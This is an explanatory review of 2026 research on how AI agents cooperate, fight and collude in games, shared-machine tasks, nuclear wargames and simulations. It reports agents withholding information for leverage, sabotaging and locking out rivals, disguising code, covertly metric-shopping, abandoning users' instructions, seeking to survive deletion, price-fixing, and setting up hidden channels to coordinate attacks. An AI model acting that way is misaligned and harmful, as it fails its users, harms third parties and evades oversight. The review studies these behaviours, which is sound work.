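*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found that older models understood the game less well than newer ones. It compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which don't reason at length, with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which do. In one game, where a player always did better by cooperating, the older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer ones always cooperated.

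The main experiment was a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and were lenient towards defection, while extortionate ones cooperated just enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating. Each model was first told that its partner's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown, and after each round it was shown a picture of the partner's face. Each older model played 702 games and each newer one played 180.

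The newer models cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, about as often as Claude 3.5 (57 per cent) and more often than GPT-4o (43 per cent). They cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. A good reputation instead of a bad one raised their cooperation by about 20 percentage points.

Facial expressions affected the older models, but among the newer ones only Gemini 3 showed a clear overall response. De Melo and colleagues suggest that the newer models rely on a partner's actions when these are informative and use facial expressions mainly when other signals conflict.

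The newer models differed most in the last round. Against generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and expressions. GPT-5.2 thus exploited the known ending but did not defect in the first round, which full backward induction would require. De Melo and colleagues caution that the older and newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training, so reasoning may not explain all the changes.

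### Unwilling or unable to help

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate when selfish play brings them no benefit. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents faced no penalty for sharing a piece and kept it after sharing. They were told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks.

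The researchers ran eight models five times each. They then automated one half of the exchange at a time to distinguish unwillingness from inability. A low score suggests that the model is withholding information if software sends every request, or that it fails to ask for what it needs or to submit finished work if software answers every request. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

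| Model | Normal play | Software sends requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The clearest case of deliberate withholding was o3. It performed almost perfectly when software shared the information, and 39 per cent of its private notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote almost none. GPT-4.1-mini answered 77 per cent of requests but submitted only 11 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information, so it failed mostly through incompetence.

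The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. It answered 95 per cent of requests in normal play, but its output fell sharply when software sent the requests. Automation may have changed its behaviour, perhaps by sending it too many messages, so this test doesn't measure only its willingness to cooperate.

Cooperation did not generally decline with capability across the eight models, despite the paper's title. The correlation between a model's score and its rating on a public leaderboard was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models. Yadav and colleagues conclude that some models adopt a competitive attitude when sharing doesn't affect their own payoff, even when instructed to help the group.

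Small changes greatly affected some models' output. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task's value, almost tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the maximum. Explicit rules to request, share and submit information promptly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding how much the other agents had earned, along with some other information, more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent.

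### Longer records of past play

Agents can sustain cooperation through repeated interaction only if they remember what happened, but a longer memory can also prolong old grievances. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in four dilemmas of up to 500 rounds. They told each model that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and that it should maximise its long-run total. They varied how many past rounds the models could see and ran each setting three times.

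In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at or above 95 per cent at every record length except zero. In the other 18, it was lower or declined. The table gives cooperation rates for four of the combinations, with and without an instruction to write out reasoning first.

| Model and game | Written reasoning | No record | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
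| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| | No | 87% | 97% | 59% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | Yes | 0% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| | No | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | Yes | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | Yes | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could gain 100 points by defecting once, but would lose 100 in every later round if its partner then stopped cooperating, so selfish play was not obviously the best choice. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 189 points a round with a record of two rounds, but 114 with a record of 80. Full cooperation would have earned 200, so this is an example of conflict that leaves players worse off.

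Liu and colleagues argue that one defection can stay in the visible record for dozens of rounds and provoke retaliation, which adds more defections to it. As records grew, the models' reasoning contained fewer words about trust and future cooperation, but not many more about betrayal. To test whether the length of the record or its content was responsible, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, which suggests that the content was responsible.

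Switching written reasoning on or off in the same model is a cleaner test than comparing different models. With an 80-round record, models cooperated less with reasoning on in 17 of the 28 combinations and more in 4, with no difference in 7. Some of the differences are small, but others are large in either direction, as the table shows for the two lower-scoring models in the trust and public goods games. In most versions of the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed only with reasoning on.

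Training can change this response. Liu and colleagues trained one of the weaker models, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round record, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. Its rate also rose from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which was not in the training examples. But 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happened, which would make it easy to exploit.

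*Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves, amplifies the memory curse. All seven of Liu's models are far weaker than the best current ones.

### Separate agents for separate users

More recent models still have trouble sharing resources. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios, usually running each one 20 times. They compared a single agent serving every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

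| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

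Much of the shortfall came from poor organisation. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the meal and trip scenarios, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so interference does not explain why the teams did badly.

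The remedies depended on the setting. Adding a lead agent tasked with maximising the total value of the work helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's team score to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues prevented agents from checking out until they had read their messages. This rescued 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, whereas simply trying again rescued 46 per cent.

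Agents can have trouble cooperating even when they share a task. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together perform worse than one alone.

Copies of one model can also fail because they reason alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, asked 50 GPT agents to choose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other almost empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The agents seem to have considered that others might follow the tip, but not that others would react to the same warning.

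Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar failure, which can happen without distrust between agents. Each of nine agents had to choose between a resource that could handle six jobs and one that could handle two. In all 24 groups that saw a record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger resource, so each group completed six jobs instead of a possible eight.

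### From selfish choices to inevitable conflict

These experiments varied the amount of written reasoning, the length of a record, the generation of the model or the number of agents, but mostly not the abilities that the inevitability claim depends on. None of the games let a model permanently disable its opponent, so they test the fear of exploitation much better than the fear of destruction.

Results also show no steady trend in cooperation across model families. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared about a dozen models with people, who typically cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of choices in prisoner's dilemma studies. Every model either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated. Only one model's contributions to a public good fell over time, as people's usually do.

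In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent when partners changed. Qwen always cooperated in both conditions, while Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent when partners changed. Models differ so much that it is risky to attribute a gap between any two of them to intelligence.

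The one-round games do support the narrower claim that a capable agent instructed to serve only itself will probably exploit a partner if nothing discourages it. If the instructions change, or if later rewards or penalties are added, the same reasoning ability can favour cooperation.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues tested this by giving the models ways to sustain cooperation in the four dilemmas, while still telling them to maximise their own points. In one version of the games, the models could agree on a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a lone defector got 3 while its partner got nothing. If a contract requires a lone defector to give its partner 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

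In another version, players could let a mediator choose for them according to a published plan. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both used it, and defect for a player that used it alone. The plan is a conditional commitment, much like the programs that read each other's code. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

The table gives the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the six models achieved. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

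| Version of the games | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no additions | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, detailed reputations | 23% | Not calculated |
| Changing partners, simple reputations | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competitive pressure therefore reduced cooperation in the original games and increased it once cooperation was rewarded. The newer models also gained more from these arrangements than GPT-4o did. With a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash achieved about 87 per cent of the possible gain, while GPT-4o achieved 24 per cent. In these games, better strategic reasoning helped models identify cooperation as the option that benefited them.

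Reputation worked less well, even though in theory it could have sustained full cooperation. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, and more detailed histories reduced cooperation slightly further. Signals of similarity may help, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that they can induce models to cooperate.

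The experimenters' software guaranteed that the contracts and mediators worked, a guarantee that rival AI systems might lack. Even so, universal defection remained an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to accept a contract or use a mediator.

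## AI agents in direct conflict: sabotage, truces and simulated crises

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could shut each other out, whereas in the social dilemmas they could only lower each other's scores. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, so at most one could do what its user had asked. None knew at first that the others existed, and each had enough control over the machine to undo the others' work or block their access. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic carried out 120 runs with each model.

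All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They were wrong at first, because each agent was only following its instructions, but they responded with sabotage, which made the suspicion true. Agents locked each other out of accounts, set up programs that kept shutting down a rival's work, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Some of the hostile software copied itself.

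Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98 per cent). Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours.

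Truces became possible when agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. They often left notes in the shared files apologising for the sabotage, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to step in. An agent could write a note without meaning it, but the notes could still help because the fight was wasting everyone's time. Removing the code was better evidence of good faith because it left an agent more exposed if the others continued the sabotage.

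### Force first, truce later

The 98 per cent figure describes only how the fights ended. In some runs, a copy of Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 won by locking the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic reports that these models often used force successfully before they resolved the conflict, and warns that more capable models can do so faster.

Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for why an agent would let locked-out rivals back in, because they can do little to harm it. Training may have given the models some regard for other agents' work or for the people in charge. One copy of Mythos Preview, while considering a lock-out, noted that it was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". Whatever its motive, the winner could restore peace only because the lock-out was reversible. In the dark forest, a successful strike destroys the rival, so the attacker cannot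 make peace later even if it regrets the attack.

### Settling the dispute by tournament

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest. They would measure how well the program performed in each language, and the winner would take over the program. The contest resembled the mock war that a LessWrong commenter proposed as a substitute for a real one.

The agents then had to agree on what to measure. In one run, the agent working in the language Rust expected Rust to win a performance test. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program. The Rust agent could gain this advantage without lying, simply by knowing better than the others which test would suit it. The losing agents may still have been better off with a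 slanted test than with hours of sabotage.

Anthropic describes the tournament as a commitment device that the agents negotiated themselves, but nothing seems to have enforced it. The losers still conceded, although Clifton's example of the holy site suggests they had no reason to. They may have valued keeping an agreement, or cared less about their assigned language than about ending the fight. An agent whose existence was at stake might not have conceded so easily.

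The losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions, and those users had no say in the contest. A settlement that suits the agents can therefore fail their users. Truces that left the choice to a person avoided this.

### Capability and the will to settle

Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", or from aligning each agent individually. Newer models did settle far more often in its results, but they differ from older ones in training as well as ability, so the comparison can't show that greater intelligence was the cause.

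Anthropic suspects that two things helped the agents settle. One was considering what the other agents wanted and how they would react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. This ability is called theory of mind, and here more of it seems to have led to peace rather than a first strike. The other was the judgement to stop and ask a person when instructions conflict. Anthropic also wants models to work for long periods without help, which may make them less likely to stop and ask.

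Its experiments on teamwork also show progress, but some of it came from agents avoiding shared work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, and the games were bad in every case. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, made changes that clashed and then abandoned them. Groups of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, shared files and still completed most of their changes.

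Teamwork was easier when one agent's mistake could not spoil another's work. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. A group running on Mythos Preview found 266, and one running on Opus 4.8 found 41. Separate Mythos Preview agents that could not communicate found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. These separate agents searched only each project's core code, and on that code agents with and without the forum were about equally efficient.

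Anthropic's conclusion is too pessimistic as a description of the fight over the shared program, because Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce on its own initiative. The conclusion is more convincing as a warning against relying on capability alone. The models best at making peace were also good at taking control by force, and a small change in training might affect which they chose.

### Spotting a liar and believing a lone witness

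Two further experiments tested whether agents trust the right sources. In the first, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. Newer models generally did better. In the routing task, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85 per cent accuracy as the scout's rate of lying rose, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

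In the second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or investment. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. The weaker groups did worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance, so discussion had made them confident in the wrong answer.

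An agent that became more suspicious of everyone would catch more liars in one test, but in the other it would dismiss more honest agents who knew something the rest did not. Mythos 5 did well on both, so its advantage was not just greater suspicion. This counts against the idea that capable agents must conclude that they can trust nobody. However, the lying scout followed a script and did not adapt when the listener grew wary, so the experiment did not test what happens when deceivers and detectors adapt to each other.

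### Copies that act alike

The agents in these experiments were usually copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their first version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They all flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

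The same thing happened in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate. They settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies that know they reason alike could in principle use that knowledge to cooperate, but these agents did not.

The agents' similarity may also have made truces easier, because three copies of Mythos 5 probably share the same idea of a fair contest. An agent from another company might have rejected the contest or exploited an agent that removed its defences. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and often different underlying models. In 2025, the peace research institute SIPRI noted that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents behave together. It also warned that if two states used AI agents for cyberattack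 and defence, each side's agents might learn that aggression worked best, and the two sides could draw each other into a wider conflict.

### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set models from three companies against each other in simulated crises, with each side leading a fictional nuclear power. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

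On each turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The leaders acted simultaneously and had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| Model | Games in which it chose tactical nuclear use or a higher option | Announcement matched action | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
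|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 72% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 50% | 25% | 38% |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose tactical nuclear use or a higher option. Two of the higher options are threats, so this may overstate how often a side fired a weapon. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

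The rules account for much of this aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some prompts included warnings that backing down would drive away allies, and one stated that whichever side struck first would probably survive and dominate. One side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, so no compromise could improve both scores. This left no bargaining range, meaning no deal that both sides preferred to war, unless the models cared about the destruction itself. Payne's simulation therefore can't show whether AI leaders would overlook such a deal if one existed.

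League and Dawson (2026) also ran a wargame between two nuclear powers with AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI models to escalate. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. Alternatively, the models may have correctly understood that the stakes were low, because the game put no lives at risk.

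### Deception, credibility and reading the opponent

In Payne's simulated crises, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when it chose options at the bottom of the escalation ladder. When it chose tactical nuclear use or something close to it, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

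The rules weaken that interpretation. Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so a false announcement could not mislead a rival about that turn. It could only affect the rival's expectations about later turns.

Payne also describes GPT-5.2 as building a reputation for restraint and then using it to launch a surprise attack. In the game Payne uses as an example, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes on the last turn and then chose that action. An accident escalated the strikes into all-out war. The attack surprised its rival, but GPT-5.2 had not misrepresented what it was about to do.

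Claude predicted its opponents most accurately, with an average error of 85 points on a ladder whose top option has a value of 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. In games without a deadline, it recognised that GPT-5.2 kept retreating from its own threats, and escalated until it won. It did not use its skill at prediction to find a settlement. Prediction helped the more aggressive side exploit the more restrained one, which is a danger whenever only one side is willing to use force.

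These predictions often failed as a deadline approached. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to total victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. Claude expected GPT-5.2 to do no more than demonstrate a nuclear weapon, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its rival's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted a milder move.

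GPT-5.2 also exploited a known last round in de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. But Payne's games with deadlines had different storylines from those without, including one about an imminent first strike, so the deadline may not have been the only cause of the change.

Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above. Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, each side regarded the other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and stayed below nuclear use for 40 turns. These were single games with different storylines, but they suggest that an agent's credibility matters less than what others expect it to do.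 For example, a reputation for restraint can reassure a peaceful rival but encourage an aggressive one to escalate.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently. The study did not compare stronger and weaker versions of the same model, so it gives no direct evidence on whether greater intelligence leads to more escalation.

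### Sixteen days in a simulated town

Agents have little time to gain or lose trust in each other during a crisis game or a four-hour fight over a program. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) of the startup Emergence AI argue that tests lasting minutes or hours miss changes in behaviour that appear over weeks. They built a simulation called Emergence World to study these changes, and the company released results from a second version in September 2026.

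Emergence World 2 ran for 16 days in seven identical worlds populated by different models. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. When they believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. The Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация* adds that a world with only Grok agents ended on the fourth day, after the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy.

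These events are weak evidence about what causes conflict. Emergence gave each agent a personality, a role and an overall aim, then introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and a false report that lawmakers planned to close the agents' world. Any of these could have produced the behaviour. Emergence ran one world for each set of models, so nobody can tell whether a second group of Grok agents would have failed too.

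### Peace at other people's expense

Agents that cooperate can still harm everyone else. Anthropic gave groups of three to eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit by selling to the public. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

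For the sellers, this solves a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose three sellers buy at 10 and share 30 customers who choose the cheapest offer. If all charge 15, each serves 10 customers and makes 50 in profit. A seller that cuts its price to 14 takes all 30 customers and makes 120, but its rivals will respond, and a price war can eliminate almost all the profit. All three sellers therefore do better by keeping the price at 15. They would get full marks on a test that measured only whether the agents cooperated, even though the 30 customers together pay 150 more than they would at the wholesale price.

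*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes more serious cases. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately set up a hidden message board. They shared attack methods and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. In an earlier case, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different Claude agents, so they could contribute to an attack without seeing all of it.

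The harm in these cases came from how readily the agents worked together, and Anderson reports no fighting among them. Duclaux and colleagues saw the same danger in AI systems that can verify each other's promises. The OpenAI case may be a poor guide to ordinary use, because the company switched off its monitoring for those tests and used models that were less likely to refuse to carry out cyberattacks.

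Preventing conflict and preventing collusion can require opposite kinds of training. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work as assistants to a coordinating agent. Training agents to resist each other's influence might reduce this deference, but could make them more hostile. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.
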